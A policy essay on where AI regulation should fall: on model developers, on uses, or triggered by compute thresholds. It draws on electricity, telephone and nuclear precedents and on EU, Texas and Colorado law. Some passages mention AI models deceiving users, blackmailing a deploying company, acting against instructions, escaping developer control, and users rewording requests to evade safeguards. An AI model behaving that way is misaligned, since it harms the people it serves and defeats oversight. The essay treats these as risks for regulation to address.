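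In *History's message about regulating AI*, published by Brookings, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler defends a more accurate version of the argument. He recommends regulating a technology's effects, and compares regulating the technology itself to regulating the wind. His examples are railway prices, the safety of railway workers, and fair access to the telegraph and telephone. But the duties in these examples fell on the companies that ran the networks. Congress also protected railway workers by requiring specific equipment, including automatic couplers and power brakes, in 1893. A legislator could follow Wheeler's advice and still place duties on AI developers if their models caused the harmful effect.

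The main historical reason for regulating electricity producers is weak for AI models, at least for now. State commissions set electricity prices because most customers had only one possible supplier, but a business can choose among several AI developers. The energy historian David E. Nye wrote in *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (2025), a blog essay, that today's technology companies have no equivalent of the local utility. The case for regulating producers is stronger for chips, where Nvidia and TSMC have few rivals.

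### Whether regulating applications worked

Some rules on applications worked. The hair dryer standard is good evidence that a rule on appliances can correct a fault in them. But it cannot show that rules on applications would have been enough for electricity as a whole, because American governments never relied on them alone.

Perault could find better support in evidence that rules on producers did harm. Lyon and Wilson's estimates suggest that state regulation substantially reduced investment in generating capacity. But the commissions they studied controlled prices and market entry, so a safety test for AI models might affect investment differently.

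The internet's success is also hard to attribute to one cause. Engineers could change its protocols without a regulator's permission, which very probably helped, but so did access to telephone lines on fair terms. Leaving the protocols unregulated also had drawbacks. The original email protocol did not verify the sender's address, which made spam and phishing easier, and email companies spent years adding checks. This shows how a weakness in a shared technology can affect everyone who builds on it, but it is a poor argument for regulating protocols, because a regulator in the early 1980s would probably not have foreseen the problem.

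### How AI differs from electricity and telephone service

| Property | Electricity | Telephone service | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer receives | Uniform current | Transmission of the customer's own messages | A model with skills and tendencies from its training |
| Copying by customers | Impossible | Impossible | Easy once the parameters are public |
| Advantage to the producer of private use | Small | Moderate, through its own equipment and services | Potentially large |
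| Faults to test for | Mainly fire, shock and waste | Four defined harms to the network | No complete list |
| Point of control | Wires and meters | Lines and exchanges | The API, but nothing after a download |
| Time to spread | Decades | Decades | Years |

A toaster gets only energy from the power station, so someone who wants a safe toaster can usually ignore the power station. An AI model gets abilities and tendencies from its developer's training, and products built on the model can inherit them. If a model tends to favour certain applicants' names, a recruitment tool that uses it may do the same. If the model can find software vulnerabilities, a customer may be able to use that skill through a product meant for something else.

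The safety of AI depends only partly on how it is applied, although Ng, following the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls safety "a property of applications". The danger of bad medical advice depends on who receives it and whether a doctor checks it, but an AI developer can make bad advice less common in every application at once. A motor maker has no comparable way to make both blenders and cars safer.

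Telephone companies' protection from liability for what callers say is also a poor precedent for AI, because an AI model composes its answers instead of transmitting someone else's words.

A power company gains little by keeping electricity for itself, because its customers can use it in the same ways. But a developer that keeps its best model private can use it for research that competitors cannot match, including research on the next model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. A law that applies only when a product is sold or deployed outside the company would not cover this internal use. AT&T is a closer precedent for a developer that competes with its own customers, for example by selling a programming tool, because AT&T sold equipment and services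 in competition with firms that depended on its lines.

A developer's control over its customers depends on how it distributes the model. Nye points out that an electric utility knew how much power a household used but could not track which appliances the household bought, while digital companies keep detailed records on their customers. A developer that sells access through an API can examine requests, so it has a better chance of noticing misuse than a power company had. If it publishes the parameters instead, it has less control than a power company, because users no longer need a connection to the developer.

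The comparison favours rules on applications partly because applications are easier to test. Underwriters Laboratories could test a light switch for a limited set of faults, and the FCC could define four ways in which a telephone might harm the network. A recruitment tool also has a definite job, so a tester can check whether it treats equally qualified men and women alike. Nobody could run such a check on a general model for every job that customers might give it.

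The implications of the speed of change are less clear. According to Nye, electrification took more than fifty years and reached one market after another, whereas digital technology is now entering almost every sector at once. Regulators therefore have less time to learn from accidents, which is a reason for early regulation of the few companies that make the models. But detailed technical rules for models may quickly become obsolete, as the a16z speakers warn. The FCC's equipment rules had this problem even though telephones changed much more slowly.

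### Nuclear licensing as a rival precedent

Supporters of rules on developers can point to nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues compare a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In both cases the danger can arise in production, so rules on particular uses, such as recruitment, would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control or a thief from stealing it. Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body, with limits on liability to encourage developers to take part.

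Kierans and colleagues carry the nuclear analogy too far when they apply it to misuse. Nuclear operators remain liable when outsiders cause harm because of inadequate plant security, and they infer from this that AI companies should be liable for downstream misuse of their systems. The nuclear rule is a good precedent for liability when someone steals a model but a poor one when a paying customer misuses it, because a nuclear operator is not liable for what its customers do with electricity.

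*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many concern weapons and treaties, but a newer group covers domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where nuclear policy would not work for AI, because the reason it would fail is informative. Comparisons with electricity and telephones can be useful in the same way.

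Nuclear licensing benefits from a well-defined accident to prevent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of assessing a reactor. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume a severe accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and check that the plant stays within fixed limits on fuel temperature and radiation. In a probabilistic analysis, they estimate how often the reactor core will be damaged, how likely radiation is to escape, and how much harm it would do outside the plant.

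Engineers can build these estimates from the failure rates of individual parts. If a cooling system fails once in 100 years and its backup independently fails one time in 1,000 when needed, both will fail together about once in 100,000 years. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), American reactor designs must be shown to be likely to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

Reactors have done worse than that target. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five cases of core damage in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), or one case every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because the count is worldwide and includes reactors that never had to meet the American target. But core damage is definite enough to count, so engineers can check their estimates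 against it.

AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage in a nuclear reactor. A takeover would be the catastrophe itself, so a regulator could not wait for takeovers to happen and count them. Better candidates would be the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself outside its developer's systems, because both are definite events that could precede wider harm. A model's ability to help with cyberattacks is harder to classify this way. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat such abilities as sources of risk, since the harm also depends on the attackers and on how well their targets defend themselves. They held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on how best to model the risks.

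Part of the difficulty is that developers do not assemble a model from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues describe models as "grown" from data and computing power. Engineers therefore cannot list a model's components and combine their failure rates, as they can for a reactor.

In his Senate statement, Ng estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century by multiplying three guesses: a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. The result is one in 10 million. Ng offers the calculation to illustrate the method, though he does believe the risk is vanishingly small.

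Multiplying the guesses in this way is safe only if each one already takes account of the earlier steps. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw that made one system go rogue might also affect the systems meant to stop it. If the chance of those systems failing were 50% instead of 1%, the total would rise to one in 200,000. Jackson and colleagues find that in most current risk models, parameters are assumed to be independent, usually without good reason. Even a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

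These measurement problems do not rule out licensing. Regulators in the United States licensed reactors in the 1950s using engineering judgement and cautious assumptions. The first large study of reactor risk, the Reactor Safety Study, came in the 1970s, and the regulator's policy statement on such risk assessment methods followed in 1995, according to *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021). But the early regulators understood the physics of a reactor better than anyone now understands the workings of a large model.

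AI licences would also be easier to evade than licences for nuclear power stations, because a power station is much harder to run in secret than a model. *Certified Safe (2024)* favours requiring approval for frontier models but accepts that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one regulators approved.

Licensing AI could also harm the wider economy more than licensing nuclear power does. A utility that finds nuclear power too expensive can build a gas plant, and its customers will get the same electricity. If licensing delayed the best AI models, the industries that build on them might have no close substitute.

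Nuclear power may also offer a lesson about insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes assigning clear liability for catastrophic AI risks and requiring insurance against them, so that insurers have a reason to study the risks and encourage safer designs. Fire insurers did both for electrical wiring, but they had frequent fires to learn from. Insurers of catastrophic AI risk would have little data, and Trout expects governments to cover losses that private companies cannot insure. He presents insurance as an addition to regulation, not a full substitute for it.

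### Lessons for placing AI rules

A legislator should identify where a hazard arises before choosing whom to regulate. If a developer's model acts against instructions inside the company, only the developer can prevent it. If a recruitment tool discriminates because the employer set it to reject people with gaps in their careers, the employer can correct the setting. A cyberattack is harder to assign to one party, because the ability comes from the developer's training, the intention comes from the user, and only the company running the API may be able to see the requests. This supports dividing the duties among them, as regulators did with electricity.

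Dividing duties requires a clear, agreed account of what each party must supply to the next. A known voltage lets an appliance maker design for it and helps a court decide who caused a fire. For AI, this account would have to include the results of the developer's tests, the model's known failures and notice of important changes. The disclosures in a16z's roadmap fall short of this. A bank would learn from them what a model is for and which languages it supports, but not how it tends to fail.

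Legislators should also expect disputes over classification. A coding agent that a developer builds on its own model could count as a model or as an application, much as broadband could count as transmission or as an information service. The a16z speakers consider the definition of AI too unstable for rules on development, but a use-based law also has to define AI, along with terms such as "hiring decision" and "medical advice". Legislators could reduce these disputes by tying each duty closely to the hazard it addresses, which Congress did not do for broadband.

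Companies will try to influence whom the rules apply to. After the electrical deaths in New York in the 1880s, Thomas Edison called for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold and he did not. Ng suspects large AI companies of exaggerating dangers to obtain licensing rules that would keep out new competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, but start-ups and their investors also have a financial interest in having the rules apply to someone else.

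## Rules on the uses of AI

Use-based rules work best when the harm comes from a recognisable decision, such as whom to hire, that a regulator or court can examine afterwards. They are little help against a dangerous model inside the company that trained it. Governments have also found it hard to write new duties for long lists of uses. By early December 2026, neither the EU's duties for high-risk AI nor Colorado's law on automated decisions had taken effect.

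### Existing law, new duties and bans

Many laws already apply to AI because they prohibit a kind of conduct, whatever tool someone uses. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup under a 1967 age-discrimination law. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup settled the case in 2023 for $365,000.

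Other use-based rules impose new duties before anyone comes to harm. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. A company that sells a system for one of these uses will have to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Organizations that use the system will have to follow the seller's instructions and assign someone competent to oversee it.

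The EU also bans some uses outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases.

Existing law can be applied to AI without listing its uses in advance, but somebody has to discover the violation. An applicant whom a program rejects may never learn that it rejected everyone over 55. New duties could reveal such a problem earlier, but they would also require paperwork for many systems that would have harmed nobody. A ban avoids the paperwork but makes sense only if it would block few legitimate uses.

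### Whether harm depends on context

The main argument for regulating uses is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may only tell an employee that a project is due and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is not given, so the model cannot distinguish this email from an ordinary one.

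Fake product reviews pose the same problem, because a model cannot check whether the person asking for a review has bought the product. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, banned businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. It also issued an order against Rytr, a writing tool with a feature for generating reviews, but reversed it in December 2025.

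Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and accept that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make an exception for child sexual abuse material.

Even for misuse, *AI safety is not a model property* sometimes holds safeguards to too high a standard. It argues that to be sure a model could not help a bioterrorist, the model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering. But an imperfect safeguard can still be worthwhile if it blocks the most dangerous requests and inconveniences few honest researchers. Cullen O'Keefe's more moderate reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. This seems right, so the importance of context does not by itself rule out duties on developers.

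Context matters much less when the model is the source of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive people would probably develop during training, and that a model's users could seldom detect it. The users might even be the victims. If a model blackmails the company that uses it, a rule requiring that company to use AI responsibly helps little.

A rule on the use of AI in hiring or medicine would not apply to a developer whose unreleased model acts against instructions inside the company. A legislator could list "AI research by a developer" as a high-risk use, but that would in effect be a rule on developers.

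### Whether safeguards stop determined users

Supporters of use-based rules also argue that bad actors can get round a model's safeguards by finding a wording that the model does not refuse, or by asking only for help that looks innocent. With an open-weight model, they can remove the safeguards altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

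Better defences are a good idea, but they are not an argument for use-based rules in particular. A criminal who ignores a developer's terms of service will also ignore a law on how to use AI. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is usually breaking the law already, so another rule on use would add little unless it made the attacker easier to catch.

Whoever runs the model may be able to detect misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring companies that host models to monitor for it and report it. An analyst reviewing hundreds of past requests from one account can have much more information than a model processing a single request. The proposal is sensible, but it is not a use-based rule, because the duty would apply to any company that hosts a model, whatever its customers use it for.

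Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. It cites an assessment that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. That may have been true in early 2024, but models have since become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### What sector regulators can reach

Sector regulators already know a good deal about what goes wrong in their fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images.

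The FDA has also adapted its procedures to software that changes. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker can retrain an algorithm within agreed limits without applying again each time. But most AI devices reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, so FDA authorisation does not prove that patients do better when doctors use the software.

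The FDA regulates medical software according to its intended use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. A company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans needs the FDA's authorisation. Although far more people may rely on a chatbot that answers questions about stroke symptoms, its developer generally does not need authorisation unless it markets the chatbot for diagnosis.

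The American health-privacy law HIPAA has a similar gap. An article in Tech Policy Press presents it as a good example of regulation that protects patients' data regardless of the technology a hospital uses. But HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it generally does not protect what someone types into a chatbot at home.

Some dangers of AI do not fall within any one sector. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* gives as examples systems that evade human control and misuse that spreads across many kinds of activity. The Center, an advocacy group, proposed a central regulator whose requirements would increase with a model's capabilities. Sector regulators could still deal with hiring tools and medical devices.

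Enforcement by existing agencies also depends on their priorities. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. An AI hiring tool is quite likely to discriminate this way, because it can learn a pattern from past hiring that nobody meant to include.

Applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday, whose software employers used to screen applicants, saying that more than a hundred of them had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Existing law may therefore apply to software vendors as well as deployers, though it may take years of litigation to settle the question.

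### Foreseeing uses and inspecting models

A developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model. An article in Fortune (2026) argues against certifying models before release for this reason. Testers would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not yet exist. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real conditions instead.

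Legislators have the same problem, usually with less technical knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that AI may create entirely new scientific, commercial and military activities, which no statute written today could list. The EU lets the Commission add to its list of high-risk uses, but officials must still notice a new danger and agree on how to describe it. A general prohibition on fraud avoids this difficulty. Because nobody can predict how people will use AI, governments have good reason to enforce existing law and watch what happens after release rather than write new duties for a fixed list of uses.

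Lists of uses work better for AI that does only one job. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models built for a specific task, such as scoring loan applications, from models that generate text or images for many purposes. The builder of a loan-scoring model has already chosen its use, so a legislator can name it. The paper also recommends that regulators look at the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a particular use, since the AI system is only one part of it.

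Deployers often cannot examine what they buy. According to another article in Tech Policy Press, a customer who reaches a model through an API can at most fine-tune it, and cannot run tests that require changing its internal parts. The article adds that paying by the amount of data discourages extensive routine testing, although falling prices have weakened that objection.

A deployer can still learn a lot from a model's outputs. An employer could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If the scores differ consistently, the employer knows it has a problem, but it may be unable to trace the cause, and it cannot retrain someone else's model. Rules can reasonably require deployers to test for bad results, but not to explain how a model works unless somebody earlier in the chain has to give them that information.

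### Who bears the burden

Perault argues that rules on developers protect large companies from competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a start-up already struggles to pay for computing power and skilled staff. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), expects liability to have the same effect, leaving only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to create general-purpose tools.

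Legislators can partly answer this objection by exempting small developers. It is harder to exempt small users without leaving many people unprotected, since a job applicant rejected by a small employer is no better off than one rejected by a large employer. Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that regulating by use or risk often covers far more activity, though it may sound friendlier to the market.

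In their later paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe an indirect drawback. If each new use of AI needs a formal assessment, senior managers will probably take control of all adoption, and ordinary employees will have less freedom to experiment. This would slow the kind of gradual redesign of work that made electric motors so valuable. Existing law has much less of this effect, because a company does not have to file anything before it tries a new use.

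Use-based rules have an advantage when the developer is abroad. If a domestic firm builds a foreign open-weight model into a hiring tool, the government can regulate that firm and the employers that buy the tool without the developer's cooperation.

### Texas House Bill 1709

The burden of a use-based law depends heavily on how it defines the use. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that Texas's House Bill 1709, with its risk-management plans and impact assessments, could have covered an employer that merely advertised a job on social media. Their reasoning goes as follows:

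1. The bill treated as a "decision" anything that could have a material effect on access to a job, including small choices made before the final one.
2. A social media platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.
3. People who never see it are less likely to apply, so the algorithm arguably affects their access to the job.
4. The employer is using that algorithm, and would therefore have to write a plan and an assessment for its use of social media.

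The same reasoning might apply to an employer that used a language model to draft the job description, if the model changed it significantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a judge might reject these results as absurd, but an employer could not count on that. Their example is a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses under federal rules. The example works just as well with a larger employer.

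Rules on AI can reasonably cover job advertisements. In 2019 researchers found that Facebook showed job advertisements to audiences that differed by sex and race, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. The EU's AI Act deliberately classifies systems for placing targeted job advertisements as high-risk. The unreasonable part of the Texas example is that an employer would have to assess an algorithm that only the platform can examine.

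Better drafting could solve much of the problem. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, for instance, exclude advertising from the definition of a "significant decision". Colorado's new law excludes language systems that companies use solely to produce content unrelated to a decision, so using one to draft a job description should not be covered.

A law that defines the decisions it covers too narrowly can miss the ones that matter most. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software rejects 950 of them, and a manager chooses one of the remaining 50. A law that applied only to the manager's choice would not cover the step that eliminated almost all the applicants.

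New York City's experience suggests that this risk is real. Since July 2023 employers there have had to publish independent bias audits of certain hiring tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and in practice employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders had no way of knowing.

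House Bill 1709 was therefore poorly drafted, though this kind of law is hard to write well. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. Texas eventually passed a much narrower law, House Bill 149, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove that intent. Employers can comply with this law far more easily, but it does little about hiring tools that discriminate by accident.

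### The EU's postponed duties

In early December 2026 the main use-based laws stood as follows:

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Nine practices | Eight since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for listed uses | Hiring, education, credit, policing and others | Start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | Safety functions in medical devices, lifts and other products | Start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |
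| Texas HB 1709 | AI that affects access to jobs and services | Never passed |
| Colorado's 2024 law | High-risk AI in important decisions | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | AI that materially influences important decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027, subject to a lawsuit |

The EU postponed its high-risk duties mainly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, in October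 2026.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also acknowledges that national governments were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance, and that these delays made the burden "heavier than expected". According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

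Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes largely cosmetic and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. She is right that most of the duties survive, but the amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system in a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI feature that only makes a lift more efficient does not count, even though lifts can be dangerous.

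Estimates of the cost are rough. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Song (2026), on the South Korean site Wikitree, gives about €29,300 per system per year, which matches an estimate in a 2021 study for the Commission. That study predates the final text of the Act, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

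The cost also falls more heavily on employers that build their own hiring tools, because they pay the whole amount. If a vendor sells one tool to 100 employers, even €40,400 comes to only about €400 per customer, plus whatever each employer spends on overseeing the tool. Duties of this kind may therefore encourage companies to buy standard products from large vendors. Perault expects rules on developers to have the same effect on competition.

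### What a ban requires of developers

The EU's bans have moved faster, partly because they do not need technical standards. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission had announced enforcement would begin in August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Union's newest ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It bans a use, but the Union gives suppliers and deployers different duties.

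A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material. A supplier breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose. A supplier also breaks it if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the supplier has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The regulation's examples of such measures include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse by users.

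A developer that sells an image generator may therefore have to change how it trains the model because of what users might do with it. The developer does not have to make misuse impossible. Under the regulation, its measures are judged against the best current practice, taking into account how it distributes the system, including whether it is released as open source.

This approach also deals with a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor identified. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves, because a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture has consented. A company can find out, so the EU's ban requires any company that offers a tool for making intimate images to provide a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

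### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first version of its AI law, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. Deployers would also have had to manage risks and write impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, has since called it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

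Colorado's AI law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature delayed it until 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In April, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to stop it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the new requirements. In the case of an employer that uses a vendor's screening tool, they would work like this:

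- The vendor gives the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and tells it about important changes.
- The employer tells applicants that it uses the tool.
- If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer explains the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days.
- The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and ask a person to reconsider, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to reverse the decision and may not simply defer to the tool.

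Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first, if it can be corrected.

The new law is probably cheaper to follow, and it helps rejected applicants find errors in the data the software used, such as wrong employment dates. But it is weaker at finding discrimination because it drops the impact assessments. An applicant who sees only one decision can rarely tell whether the tool rejects women more often than men. Colorado's general discrimination law still applies, and courts will divide liability between vendor and employer according to fault.

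The documentation may also not cover the original source of a problem. The law exempts a company that has no actual knowledge that its component is used in a decision-making tool. If the bias came from a general-purpose model, the model's developer might not have to give the vendor any information about it.

There is still disagreement, as there was in Texas, about how much an AI output must influence a decision for the law to apply. The statute covers an output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. In October 2026 the attorney general published draft rules that would presume material influence in some circumstances. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption goes beyond the statute and that the state has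 published no estimate of the costs. It also asks for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules.

The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", even though the state had already repealed it.

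The 1 January start date may also have little practical effect at first. A federal court has barred the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. The order covers both the original law and its replacement, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

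## Rules triggered by the model

Model-based rules can make a developer test and secure a model before any customer uses it. Their main weakness is the trigger. Training computation is fairly easy to count, but it has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Tests for dangerous abilities are more relevant but less reliable. A law can use computation to decide which models a developer must test, then use the test results to decide what safeguards each model needs. The US government restricted several new models in 2026 without publishing a threshold for either computation or test results.

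### The case for starting with the model

A model acquires most of its dangerous abilities in training, when only the developer can examine it. Regulators would have few developers to supervise, because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also correct a fault for every customer at once.

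Testing benefits from the same economy of scale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Hardly any of Anthropic's customers could have repeated that work. But a regulator's mistake about a frontier model also affects every product that depends on it, whereas hospitals lose only one tool if their regulator wrongly rejects a diagnostic tool.

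### Counting operations

Most model-based laws use a compute threshold. An operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and engineers usually estimate the total for a training run with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations for each parameter.

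Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 that California has used. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same model.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
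|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The examples are old because developers of newer closed models rarely publish these figures. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so only those 37 billion count in the formula.

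Both thresholds count the total operations used in training, not operations per second, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly describe California's figure. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a developer would reach the 10^26 threshold in 29 days with 100,000 chips or in 290 days with 10,000.

### Why computation is a weakening proxy

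Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation with academics, activists and companies, give several reasons why legislators favor training computation as a trigger. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable than others of the same type. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, and a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. But nobody has found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California bill. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill's supporters chose that number to cover the generation after GPT-4.

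The most serious problem is that developers have found other ways to improve a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better when it has more time. This computation takes place after training, so it does not count toward the threshold. It is also small compared with training. A model the size of Llama 3.1 needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a million tokens of reasoning would take about one 47-millionth of the computation used to train it. A user who pays for a longer answer can therefore get better results from a model without changing its legal status.

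Models such as o1 also depend on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This happens after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from 2025 that training after this stage used 10 to 20% of the total computation, and many observers expected the share to grow. A law can include these operations in its total, but the formula above leaves some of them out. Each token of an attempt takes about 2N operations to write and another 6N to learn from.

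Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises a similar question about what to count. The EU's AI Act includes the computation used to generate it. It is harder to decide how to count a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or an experimental technique that uses a great deal of computation and achieves nothing. If models continue to learn while people use them, their training never ends, and almost any popular one could eventually pass the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

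Small models can also match larger ones. OpenAI's o3-mini equalled o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, although it was probably trained with well under 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's R1, which was comparable to o1 in reasoning when it appeared in January 2025, was made by training DeepSeek-V3 further. For R1 to reach even the EU's threshold, the further training would have had to use twice as much computation as V3's training. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training at $294,000, which is far too little to pay for that much computation.

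Better methods and cheaper chips undermine a fixed threshold in opposite ways. If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, as they did through 2024, a developer could match a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations using only 10^25 two years later. Some models would then fall below the threshold despite having abilities that used to require exceeding it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies reach any given number of operations, so the threshold would also cover models that were no longer near the frontier.

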